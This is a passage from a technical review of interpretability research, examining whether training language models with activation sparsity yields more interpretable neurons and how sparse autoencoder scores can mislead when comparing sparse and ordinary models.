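8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3

A layer with 8 active neurons should therefore perform as well as one with 64 if it is 2.3 times as wide. The exponents are uncertain, and the extremes of their 95% intervals give a ratio between 1.9 and 3.0. The formula also predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss is 1.466. That error is more than half the increase in loss that the formula predicts when the number of active neurons is cut from 64 to 8.

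The figure of 2.3 compares two sparse models, so it does not measure how much larger a model with interpretable neurons must be than a dense one. The dense model that matched the main model's loss had only 1,024 neurons per layer, so going from no top-k rule to k = 8 took eight times the width. This raised the number of MLP weights from 2.6 million to about 21 million. Describing every neuron also means describing eight times as many.

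The researchers point out that mixture-of-experts models already widen their MLP layers by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation. Those models save computation by choosing whole blocks of neurons at once, which a top-k rule over single neurons can't do, so their example doesn't show that top-k models can be widened as efficiently.

### Squeezing a sparse layer into a dense one

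Korznikov and colleagues also used the main model to observe how neurons become polysemantic. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs from the same inputs as the model's middle layer, which has 8,192 sparse neurons. The copy was fairly accurate, with a normalized error of 0.078. For each sparse neuron, they then measured the average activation of every dense neuron on the tokens where the sparse neuron fired.

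About 20 dense neurons account for 80% of the activity that goes with a typical sparse neuron. In the other direction, it takes about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of what a dense neuron responds to. One dense neuron, for example, combines four sparse neurons that have little to do with each other:

- one that fires on "own" and promotes body parts
- one that fires on "they" and promotes verbs
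- one that fires on "together" and promotes "again" or "in"
- one that fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time

The 150 follows almost automatically from the 20. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons is linked to 20 dense ones, there are about 164,000 links, or 160 for each of the 1,024 dense neurons. The 20 is more informative because it shows that the copy uses only a small part of the layer for each sparse neuron. Both numbers may be too high, since a sparse neuron almost always fires alongside seven others, and the method also picks up the dense neurons that respond to those.

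The neurons' weights are consistent with this finding. The researchers predicted each dense neuron's weights by averaging those of the sparse neurons it responds to, in proportion to how strongly it responds to each one. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weights was typically about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the sparse neurons. Sparse neurons that often fire together also tended to share dense neurons.

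This is good evidence that a narrow dense layer can store a wide sparse one in superposition, with features from real text rather than a toy problem. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because the dense layer was trained only to copy, using squared error, and not to predict tokens. A dense model trained on the same stories from the start might learn different features.

### A top-k rule on the residual stream

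Takahashi and colleagues apply the top-k rule to the residual stream, so the "neurons" they interpret are its coordinates. They trained models of 8, 16 and 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web pages, a much broader dataset than TinyStories. Every layer except the last two keeps 64 coordinates.

To measure how selective a coordinate is, they calculate its average activation on each token in the vocabulary, scale these averages to sum to 1, and take the entropy:

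H = −Σ p_d log p_d

where p_d is the share belonging to token d. H is zero if the coordinate responds to only one token and highest if it responds equally to all of them. In the ordinary 24-layer model, the average was about 9.4 in the earliest layers and between 8 and 9 near the output. In the top-k models it stayed between 6 and 7, then rose sharply in the two final layers, which have no top-k rule.

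So the coordinates respond to fewer tokens, but that doesn't necessarily make them easier to understand. A coordinate that fires on "work" and "seventeen" has very low entropy, while one that detects sarcasm would have high entropy. The comparison with the ordinary model is also uncertain. The formula needs non-negative averages, but coordinates of an ordinary residual stream are often negative, and the paper does not explain how it dealt with them.

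The researchers' second measure is meant to capture meaning. They take the tokens that activate a coordinate most, compute how similar each pair's embeddings are, and calculate the entropy of those similarities. The top-k models again score lower, at 3.0 to 3.7 compared with about 4.3. But this entropy is low whenever the similarities are about equal, even if they are all near zero, so a group of unrelated words could score as well as a group of synonyms.

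Their steering examples are more persuasive. They added a constant to a single coordinate while the model continued the phrase "Once upon a time". Raising the coordinate for "work" produced a story about a power plant and a challenging project, and raising one for numbers produced a long string of number words. The coordinates also have a practical advantage over SAEs, which must be retrained for every checkpoint. The "work" coordinate kept the same position throughout training, so the researchers could see it become selective in the lower layers first and later in nearly all of them. However, they chose which examples to show, and they report no matching test on the ordinary model.

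The rule was expensive. Takahashi and colleagues write that accuracy remains "largely on par with the baseline", but their own results for the 24-layer models don't support this:

| Model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, ordinary | 11.8 | 56.3% | 32.1% | 48.9% | 31.6% |
| Width 1,024, top-k | 15.0 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 49.6% | 33.3% |
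| Width 2,048, ordinary | 9.3 | 64.1% | 37.5% | 53.2% | 38.8% |
| Width 2,048, top-k | 11.6 | 32.6% | 27.9% | 52.3% | 35.1% |

ARC-Easy asks school science questions, mostly with four options, so the top-k models score not far above chance. WinoGrande has two options, and all four models score close to 50%, so their similar scores there are not very informative. The only real evidence in the rule's favor is the narrower model's small gain on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

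A top-k model with twice the width of the ordinary model has about the same perplexity (11.6 and 11.8), but its ARC-Easy score is 24 points lower. Some of the paper's accuracy figures may be misprints, because its appendix repeats rows for models with different settings. But ARC-Easy scores fall by at least 19 points in all six pairs of models, so a misprint is unlikely to explain the drop.

The rule probably harms performance this much because of where it applies. In the TinyStories models, eight neurons can write to all 256 coordinates of the stream, which carries everything forward. Here, whatever one layer passes to the next has to fit into 64 coordinates.

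### Simple stories and simple features

Neither project shows that a model trained on ordinary pretraining text can have both interpretable neurons and an acceptable loss. The TinyStories models have both, but they only have to model children's stories. The web-text models were trained on data closer to ordinary pretraining text, and they lose much of their ability.

TinyStories is an easy case for monosemantic neurons, because the stories reuse a small stock of characters, events and morals. "Learned a lesson" can have its own neuron because so many of the stories end with one. A model of the whole web would need features for chemistry, case law and dozens of languages, so a layer of the same width would probably have too few neurons. We can't use the fitted formula to estimate how much wider the layer would have to be, because it predicts loss, not interpretability.

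The features are also simple. Most of the 20 neurons the researchers examined by hand respond to a particular word or short phrase, such as "who", "Today", "dizzy" or "made sure". Some depend on context, like the one that fires on "from" in "tired from playing", but even that is a pattern of two or three words. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond models of this size. Word-level neurons are easy to describe, and the descriptions are easy to check, so scores might fall in a model with more abstract features. But the dense models learned from the same stories, so simple features alone can't explain why their neurons scored so much lower.

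### Sparse activations alongside sparse weights

A neuron in a top-k layer rarely fires, but it still reads from every coordinate of the residual stream and writes to every coordinate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted these connections instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained their models on Python code, and in the sparsest ones about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Circuits for simple coding tasks were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss.

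These models also have a mild form of activation sparsity. A rule keeps only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values at various points in the attention and MLP blocks. Gao and colleagues varied this fraction and found that some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse. They also found that sparser weights let them keep more activations without the features becoming polysemantic. Sparse weights therefore seem to help prevent polysemantic features, so a model that has them may not need a rule as severe as keeping 8 of 8,192 neurons active.

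Residual-stream activations also became more concentrated in a few large values as the weights became sparser, though no rule required it. Single weights are easier to interpret in sparse models too. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) could reliably describe when a weight matters for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. But some units in weight-sparse models are still polysemantic, and these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, far more than activation sparsity requires.

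### What ordinary neurons can already do

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge an assumption behind the case for sparse training, that ordinary neurons are a poor starting point. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a standard model with gated MLP blocks and no sparsity penalty, and compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE latents.

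The task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". The researchers selected the most important units using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. With all other units set to their average values, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Setting only those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of the preference. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of latents from SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

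Earlier work had found neurons much less competitive, for two reasons. First, researchers had usually tested the MLP block's output, whose coordinates have no special meaning, instead of its hidden activations. Switching to these made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the rest of the gap came from how researchers estimated each unit's importance. Arora and colleagues replace the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that match it on the current input, then multiply the change in a unit's activation between the two sentences by its gradient. This takes one backward pass and worked better than the usual method, which took ten.

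They also traced how a chat version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method identified 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for capitals and one for saying "Austin". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

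The 200 neurons in Llama and the median of 12 in the TinyStories model can't be compared directly. Llama is much larger, the tasks differ, and setting units to their averages, unlike setting them to zero, preserves whatever the test sentences have in common. The doubts about faithfulness also apply here. A commenter on Drori's post suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons has a similar problem. It probably affects Arora and colleagues less, because they rank units by estimated importance instead of searching for a combination that gives the right answer.

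If ordinary neurons already give small circuits, sparse training adds less than its advocates suggest. It also doesn't make breaking an MLP block's output into neuron contributions more exact, because those contributions add up exactly to the output in dense models too.

Sparse training may still make neurons respond to the same thing in every context. A small circuit requires only that few neurons matter for one behavior. A neuron that responds to both Korean text and plural nouns could belong to the agreement circuit, and its response to Korean wouldn't affect the results because none of the test sentences are in Korean. But the label "plural nouns" would misdescribe what the neuron does on other text. The TinyStories scores are relevant to this problem because they test whether a description predicts a neuron's firing on new text, and the top-k neurons scored much better than dense neurons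 in a layer of the same width.

The Dallas example shows why this would be useful in a large model. Arora and colleagues concede that their fuller circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and their account of the Dallas prompt leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons the method found. If a top-k rule made most of those neurons as easy to describe as the ones in the TinyStories model, researchers could explain far more of the circuit, even if it were no smaller.

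## When does a better dictionary score fail to mean a better dictionary?

An SAE can score higher on a model trained with an activation sparsity penalty than on an ordinary one without being any better at finding features. The penalty changes the activations that the SAE reconstructs, and some of those changes raise the scores by themselves.

### A dictionary that copies the neurons

Suppose an MLP layer has four neurons and outputs (0, 3, 0, 1) on some token. An SAE with four latents can use one neuron's axis as the direction of each latent:

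(0, 3, 0, 1) = 3 · (0, 1, 0, 0) + 1 · (0, 0, 0, 1)

The reconstruction is exact and uses two latents. The same dictionary also reconstructs all other tokens exactly, so if K neurons are active per token, its error is zero and its L0 is K. But we learn nothing new from it, because if the second neuron responds to both surnames and semicolons, so does the second latent. In a gated layer, where activations can be negative, the dictionary needs two latents per neuron, one for each sign, but its L0 is still K.

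Copying neurons could easily decide a comparison between SAEs. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models from Sakana AI and NVIDIA, an SAE with 64 active latents could copy all of the roughly 29 neurons active on a typical token in the sparse model, but only the 64 largest of about 911 in the other model. The sparse model's SAE would score better even if the neurons in both models were equally polysemantic. Transcoders have the same problem in layers without gates, because the MLP block is itself a perfect transcoder with an L0 equal to its number of active neurons.

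A dictionary improves on the neurons if it needs fewer than K latents. If the second and fourth neurons always fire together in a ratio of 3 to 1, a single latent pointing along (0, 0.95, 0, 0.32) rebuilds the vector exactly, while keeping only the larger neuron leaves a squared error of a tenth of the vector's squared norm. This suggests a simple baseline for SAEs trained on hidden activations: keep the k largest neurons on each token, set the rest to zero and measure the error. An SAE reconstructs better than the neurons only if its error is lower than this at the same L0.

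In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) also used a model's own units as a baseline, but for a different score. They rated how well a unit's activations separate texts on different topics, from 0 to 1. On one dataset, the units of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.405, an SAE with about 16,000 latents scored 0.621, and one with about 65,000 scored 0.680. The wider SAE scored higher on all five datasets at a similar L0, so a comparison between models should use SAEs of equal width.

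### Smaller activations

An L1 penalty also makes activations smaller. Suppose it halves the vector above, and the SAE makes the same mistakes in proportion:

| | Original | Half the size |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (0, 3, 0, 1) | (0, 1.5, 0, 0.5) |
| Squared size | 10 | 2.5 |
| Squared error | 2 | 0.5 |
| Error divided by squared size | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If activations shrink to half their size, the raw squared error can fall to a quarter even though the dictionary is no better. Dividing the error by the activations' squared size or variance removes the difference.

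If the SAE has its own L1 penalty, normalizing the score afterwards doesn't fully correct for smaller activations. In the earlier example of an SAE with one latent, the penalty shrank a target of 3 to 2.5, leaving 2.8% of the squared size as error. It would shrink a target of 1.5 to 1, leaving 11%. Halving the activations has the same effect as doubling λ, so an SAE trained with the same λ on a model with smaller activations will tend to have a higher normalized error and a lower L0. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling each model's activations to the same average size before training the SAEs.

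### Dead neurons and weaker models

A dead neuron is always zero, so it adds nothing to the error or the variance, but it does reduce the number of dimensions the SAE has to reconstruct. If 30% of 5,632 neurons are dead, a dictionary of 16,384 latents has 4.2 latents per living neuron, compared with 2.9 if none were dead. In a simple case where data varies equally in every direction and has no other structure, two fixed directions leave half the variance unexplained if the data has four dimensions, but only a third if it has three.

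The Sakana AI and NVIDIA researchers also trained an equally sparse version of their model in which they revived dead neurons, and it would be a good control for this. Any difference between SAEs trained on the two versions would come mainly from the dead neurons. Their effect should be weaker in the residual stream, because the roughly 3,900 living neurons in each layer still outnumber the 2,048 dimensions they write to.

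A dictionary may score better because the underlying model is weaker and its activations represent less, which makes them easier to reconstruct. In the extreme case, a model ignores context and its residual stream holds only the current token's embedding. A dictionary with one latent per vocabulary token would reconstruct that stream perfectly at an L0 of 1, and every latent would have a simple description, such as "the word *papers*".

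This effect is probably small for a model whose loss is 2% higher than its counterpart's. It is a more serious concern for models with a top-k rule on the residual stream, because their predictions became much worse.

### Good scores from random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, though some versions kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained models with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared. They then trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on the residual streams.

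In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that interpretability scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

Many latents in the random models fired on one word, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, and a latent for a single token is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how token-specific each latent was using the entropy of its activations over tokens, which is low when the latent responds to only a few. This entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but it was usually lower in the random ones, where latents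 didn't become more complex in later layers.

Takahashi and colleagues used low token entropy as evidence that their coordinates were easier to interpret. Low entropy may mean that a coordinate represents one clear thing, but it may also mean that the model has learned little beyond the identity of each token. This ambiguity complicates the case for top-k rules on the residual stream.

Heap and colleagues also found that a random network can make its inputs easier to decompose. When they passed word vectors through a random two-layer network with ReLU, SAEs explained more of the variance at the same sparsity. A top-k rule might have a similar effect before any training. Training SAEs on randomly initialized versions of both the sparse and the ordinary architecture could test this.

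### Good scores from nearly random dictionaries

The dictionary can also be close to random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

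All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but a plain TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. These are enough for a good reconstruction score because, by a rough calculation, the most common 8% account for about 55% of all feature activity in this data. The same bias would be a problem in a sparse language model if its neurons came to represent rarer, more specific things.

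Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B while restricting what the SAEs could learn. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random vectors with the same overall spread as the activations. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third version fixed the encoder, which determines when each latent fires. These are the results at an L0 of 160:

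| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the most relevant latent, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others. The SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting points scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Very few latents were dead in any version. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a low share of dead latents shows how much of the dictionary is in use, but not whether its latents match the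 model's features.

The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons on each of the other two scores in the table. The paper therefore overstates the result when it describes the restricted SAEs as matching the trained ones. The restricted version that came closest is also less random than it sounds, because its latents could move a long way toward real features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, while two random directions in the stream's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

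Even so, the results show that some scores change little when a dictionary is heavily restricted. If that restriction lowers the interpretability score by only 0.02, a gain of 0.02 from sparse training would be weak evidence that the dictionary is better.

### When one direction dominates the score

Normalized error has a blind spot of its own. Many transformers produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates of the residual stream on a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that because of these values, a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. SAEs rebuild that direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then

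reported error ≈ (1 − w) × error on everything else

Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

Sparse training could change the share of activation variance that lies along the main direction, and reported errors would then no longer be comparable between models. Suppose two SAEs both reconstruct the main direction fully and leave 20% of the remaining variance unexplained. If the main direction has 97% of the variance in one model and 70% in the other, the reported errors are 0.6% and 6%. The second error is ten times larger, though the two dictionaries are equally good on the remaining variance, which is the part that matters.

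The main direction also affects which latents seem important. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of a TopK SAE by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They then checked whether SAEs trained from other random seeds had a latent with a similar direction, meaning a cosine of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, few of the 50 most important latents had a match. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK SAE changed this almost completely:

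| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 latents with a match in another run | 6.4% | 94.9% |
| L0 | 64.00 | 63.47 |
| Error outside the main direction | 0.1394 | 0.1387 |

For example, suppose the SAE has to reconstruct (10, 0). It can use one latent with direction (1, 0) at strength 10, or two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), both at strength 10. The second coordinates of the two latents cancel, so the reconstruction is equally exact. A TopK rule that allows 64 latents does not favor either solution, and there are infinitely many others like the second, so each seed can end up with a different one. Removing the first of the two latents leaves (5, −8.7), which is badly wrong in both coordinates, and this makes the removed latent look very important. An L1 penalty favors the single latent because its total strength is 10 instead of 20.

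Delisle and Tan's result shows that L0 and reconstruction error can stay almost constant while the list of important latents goes from nearly arbitrary to nearly the same in every run. It doesn't show that sparse pretraining helps, because they applied this penalty to the SAE's latents rather than to the language model's activations.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found evidence that such directions are not just noise. They studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, including some that reconstruct the residual stream's main directions. When they trained a new SAE with the subspace spanned by these latents removed, it learned almost no such latents, which suggests that they reflect something in the model itself. Delisle and Tan therefore keep the main direction but handle it separately. They subtract it before training the SAE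 and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 latents then had a match in another run, and the reconstruction error outside the main direction fell by up to 34%.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that SAE latents are correct. If the loss rewards mixing two features that often occur together, every run may mix them.

### Designing a fair comparison

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of an SAE's success, as simple as test loss, but found nothing satisfactory. A fair test of sparse training therefore needs several scores. It also needs models that differ as little as possible apart from the sparsity penalty.

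#### The language models

Each sparse model needs at least two dense models for comparison, one with the same loss and one with the same number of neurons per layer, because a single fully trained model usually can't match both. In the TinyStories study, the dense model with the same loss had only an eighth as many neurons per layer. If the sparse model's SAE outscores only the SAE of the equally wide model, the sparse model may simply represent less. If it outscores only the SAE of the model with equal loss, the extra width may be the cause. Stopping the wide dense model's training early would match both loss and width, but an undertrained model may differ in other ways. All the models should train on the same text.

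The SAEs should reconstruct the residual stream, where they can't copy neurons. Researchers should compare several depths, because an L1 penalty changes which layers have the most active neurons.

#### The SAEs

SAEs being compared should have the same design and width and train on the same number of tokens, because a similar reconstruction error can't make up for unequal data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 25 or 50 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the reference. But for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference was 2% with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. Interpretability scores sometimes fell as the data increased.

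*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard. With unlimited data, independent runs should give nearly the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign. Data is always limited in practice, but researchers can report how many latents recur between runs.

Researchers should also train SAEs at several values of L0 and compare error across the whole range, because the curves may cross. One model's SAE might have a lower error than the other's at an L0 of 32 (0.25 against 0.30) but a higher error at 128 (0.15 against 0.12). If only one of these points were reported, the choice of L0 would determine which model looked better.

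#### The scores

The rise in loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations can favor a weak model, because its loss is already high. A random model, for example, predicts badly with or without the SAE, so a small rise in its loss doesn't show that the dictionary is good. Suppose the SAE raises a sparse model's loss by 0.100, from 2.297 to 2.397, and an ordinary model's by 0.110, from 2.255 to 2.365. The rise is smaller in the sparse model, but the ordinary model still predicts better with its SAE in place. Researchers should therefore report the loss with the SAE in place as well as the rise. When the two models start with the same loss, both measures give the same ranking.

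When a dictionary is scored for interpretability, the text used to test a latent's description should be separate from the text used to write it, and the test should include inactive examples that nearly fit the description. The score also depends on which language models write and test the descriptions. Delisle and Tan scored the most important latents of an SAE for Pythia 1.4B twice, using separate sets of articles for writing and testing descriptions. Their scores measure how well predictions separate active from inactive examples, and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model tested them, and 0.669 when the two swapped roles.

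#### The number of runs

Small differences in score are hard to trust because scores vary between repeated evaluations and between training seeds. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times and calculated that two single interpretability scores must differ by at least 0.016 before the difference is reliable. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design from three seeds each, and on several benchmark scores, the best variant was different for each seed. On two benchmarks, SCR and TPP, scores fell at some settings as the SAEs trained for longer, and Chanin advises against using them.

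Researchers also need to train each language model with several seeds, since a difference between one sparse model and one ordinary model could be due to chance. With a sparse model and two baselines, three seeds of each, five values of L0 and three SAE seeds, they would have to train 135 SAEs for each depth. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each SAE on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. At that rate, all 135 would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, though SAEs for models as small as the TinyStories ones would take far less.

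## Do sparse autoencoders work better on models trained to be sparse?

Few researchers have compared SAEs trained on a sparse language model with SAEs trained on an ordinary one. In one comparison, the SAE reconstructed the sparse model's activations less accurately than the ordinary model's, and in another it reconstructed them more accurately. Neither difference shows which dictionary was better. In a third study, researchers trained SAEs on a sparse model's MLP outputs, for which they already knew the right dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed the outputs well but didn't find that dictionary.

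### A top-k rule in a small model

*Training for Interpretability*, an essay on the hisku Substack, describes transformers of about 30 million parameters trained on TinyStories, each with six layers and a 384-dimensional residual stream. The author trained one model for 50,000 steps at each setting, then froze the models and trained SAEs on them.

Some of the models were trained with an L1 penalty on their activations, and others with a top-k rule that kept the largest 10% or 25% of activations in each layer. The parameter count implies 1,536 neurons per layer, so the 10% rule keeps about 154. This rule is far milder than the one in the main TinyStories model of Korznikov and colleagues, which keeps 8 of 8,192.

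The author also tried two penalties that don't aim at sparsity. One discourages correlation between neurons. The other directly penalizes polysemanticity, which the author measures as the entropy of a neuron's activations across categories of context, such as animals, verbs and colors.

| Model | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.8 | – |
| Top-k, 10% | 20.5 | −30% |
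| Penalty on entropy, λ = 0.001 | about 20.3 | −20% |
| Penalty on correlation, λ = 0.01 | about 21.3 | +15% |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.001 | about 22.8 | −5% |

The top-k rule reduced polysemanticity more than the correlation penalty, which was designed to reduce it. The penalty cut correlations between neurons by about 40%, but the neurons became more polysemantic. A neuron can be uncorrelated with every other neuron and still respond to several unrelated things.

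Some of the top-k rule's 30% may come from deleting weak activations. Suppose a neuron's average activations in four categories are 4, 2, 1 and 1, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits. If the rule removes the two weakest, the entropy falls to 0.92 bits. The neuron then fires in fewer contexts, but it still responds most strongly to the same two categories and hasn't learned anything more specific.

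The author also judged 20 neurons from each model by hand, using the ten examples that activated each neuron most. Nine of the top-k model's neurons and five of the ordinary model's looked monosemantic, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 35% of the top-k model's neurons never fired on the validation data.

The SAEs trained on the top-k model used fewer latents per token than those trained on the ordinary model, but their reconstruction error was higher. The author, who gives no figures for either, suggests that a top-k rule makes the activations sparse without separating the features behind them. That could be right, but an SAE that uses fewer latents nearly always reconstructs less accurately on any model. Suppose the ordinary model's SAE has an error of 0.10 with 60 active latents, and the top-k model's has an error of 0.13 with 40. If we retrained the ordinary model's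 SAE to use 40 latents, its error might rise to 0.13, which would mean the top-k rule made no difference to the SAE, or to 0.20, which would mean it helped. The essay also omits where in the model the SAEs were trained and whether the error was normalized, so a difference in the size of the activations could account for part of the result.

### Why the L1 penalty was so expensive

The L1 penalty raised the small model's cross-entropy by about 0.14 and still left 60% of its neurons active, down from 85%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model from Sakana AI and NVIDIA, an L1 penalty raised cross-entropy by only 0.04 and left 0.5% of neurons active. The essay concludes that L1 is too crude because it weakens every activation instead of selecting which neurons stay active, but the details of the experiment suggest other explanations for the small model's result.

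The essay calls the model "GPT-2-style" without naming its activation function. GPT-2 uses GELU, and the 85% figure fits GELU much better than ReLU, because only 16% of neurons were active in the 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model even without a penalty. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov and colleagues took three networks trained with GELU, in which 1.5% to 8% of activations were zero, replaced GELU with ReLU, and trained them for one more epoch. The share of zeros rose to between 58% and 74%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

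Like SiLU, GELU makes it hard for an L1 penalty to switch a neuron off. GELU's output reaches its minimum, about −0.17, when the input is −0.75, so the penalty pushes any input between −0.75 and 0 up toward 0. Inputs therefore tend to collect near zero, where a small change in the residual stream turns the neuron on again.

The penalty was also probably much stronger. The essay gives λ = 0.001 without specifying whether the penalty sums or averages over neurons. The rise in cross-entropy suggests a sum, as it does for *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. An averaged penalty could explain the rise only if the average activation in the unpenalized model were above 140, whereas a sum over 1,536 neurons would require an average of only about 0.09.

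If both penalties sum over neurons and treat layers in the same way, the small model's penalty per unit of activation was 50 times the larger model's at the recommended λ of 0.00002. It was also ten times the strongest penalty in that study, which left less than one neuron active on average. A ReLU model would probably have had almost no active neurons under such a penalty, so the 60% of neurons that stayed active are another sign that the small model used GELU.

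The researchers at Sakana AI and NVIDIA tried seven nonzero penalty strengths, none above 0.0001. The essay's author tried two, 0.001 and 0.01, and writes that weaker penalties had no measurable effect, but doesn't list any weaker strengths.

The small models may also have been undertrained. Korznikov and colleagues' dense TinyStories model with 1,024 neurons per layer has fewer MLP weights than the essay's ordinary model, but its perplexity is about 4.3, compared with 19.8 for the essay's model. Different tokenizers could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. The essay is therefore weak evidence against L1 penalties in well-trained ReLU models, and its L1 result is not a general comparison of L1 and top-k.

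### A model with sparse block outputs

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, with sparsity in the MLP block's output instead. Their MLP block contains 768 small networks called experts. Each expert reads the whole residual vector, has eight hidden neurons and writes to one of the residual stream's 768 coordinates. A router chooses 38 experts for each token, so at most 38 coordinates of the block's output are nonzero, though the residual stream is still dense.

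The researchers trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. The ordinary model uses about the same amount of computation per token as the sparse one but has 104 million parameters, compared with 274 million. The sparse model predicted slightly better, with a cross-entropy of 2.417 against 2.452, so a better SAE score on it can't be explained by its being a weaker model with less to represent.

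They then trained an SAE on the MLP output at every layer of both models. Each SAE had 12,288 latents, 38 of them active on each token. To score a latent, a language model described it from 20 passages that activated it strongly, then rated how well the description fitted 20 other such passages. A vague description such as "technical text" would fit almost any passage, so the researchers also rated how well a description of a different latent fitted the same 20 passages. If r is the score of the right description and q the score of the wrong one, both between 0 and 1, then

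specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

A latent scores 0 if its own description fits it no better than another latent's does, and 1 if its description fits perfectly. The researchers scored the 768 output coordinates the same way.

| | Ordinary model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance the SAE leaves unexplained | 0.0622 | 0.0028 |
| Dead latents | 52% | 70% |
| Specificity of SAE latents | 0.489 | 0.556 |
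| Specificity of the output coordinates | 0.375 | 0.523 |

The sparse model's SAE has a 22 times smaller error, but this is weak evidence about the quality of its dictionary. The SAE can use 38 latents at a time, the same as the number of coordinates that can be nonzero. A dictionary with two latents per coordinate, one for each sign, could therefore copy the coordinates with no error using only 1,536 latents. The trained SAE did slightly worse than this copying dictionary would. It had about 3,700 living latents, more than it needed for copying, so it may have learned some combinations of coordinates or several versions of the same coordinate.

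The specificity scores are more informative, because a latent that copies a coordinate isn't necessarily easy to describe. The sparse model's latents scored 0.067 higher (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.110), and they scored higher in 15 of the 19 layers. This is some of the best evidence so far that SAE latents can be easier to interpret in a model trained to be sparse.

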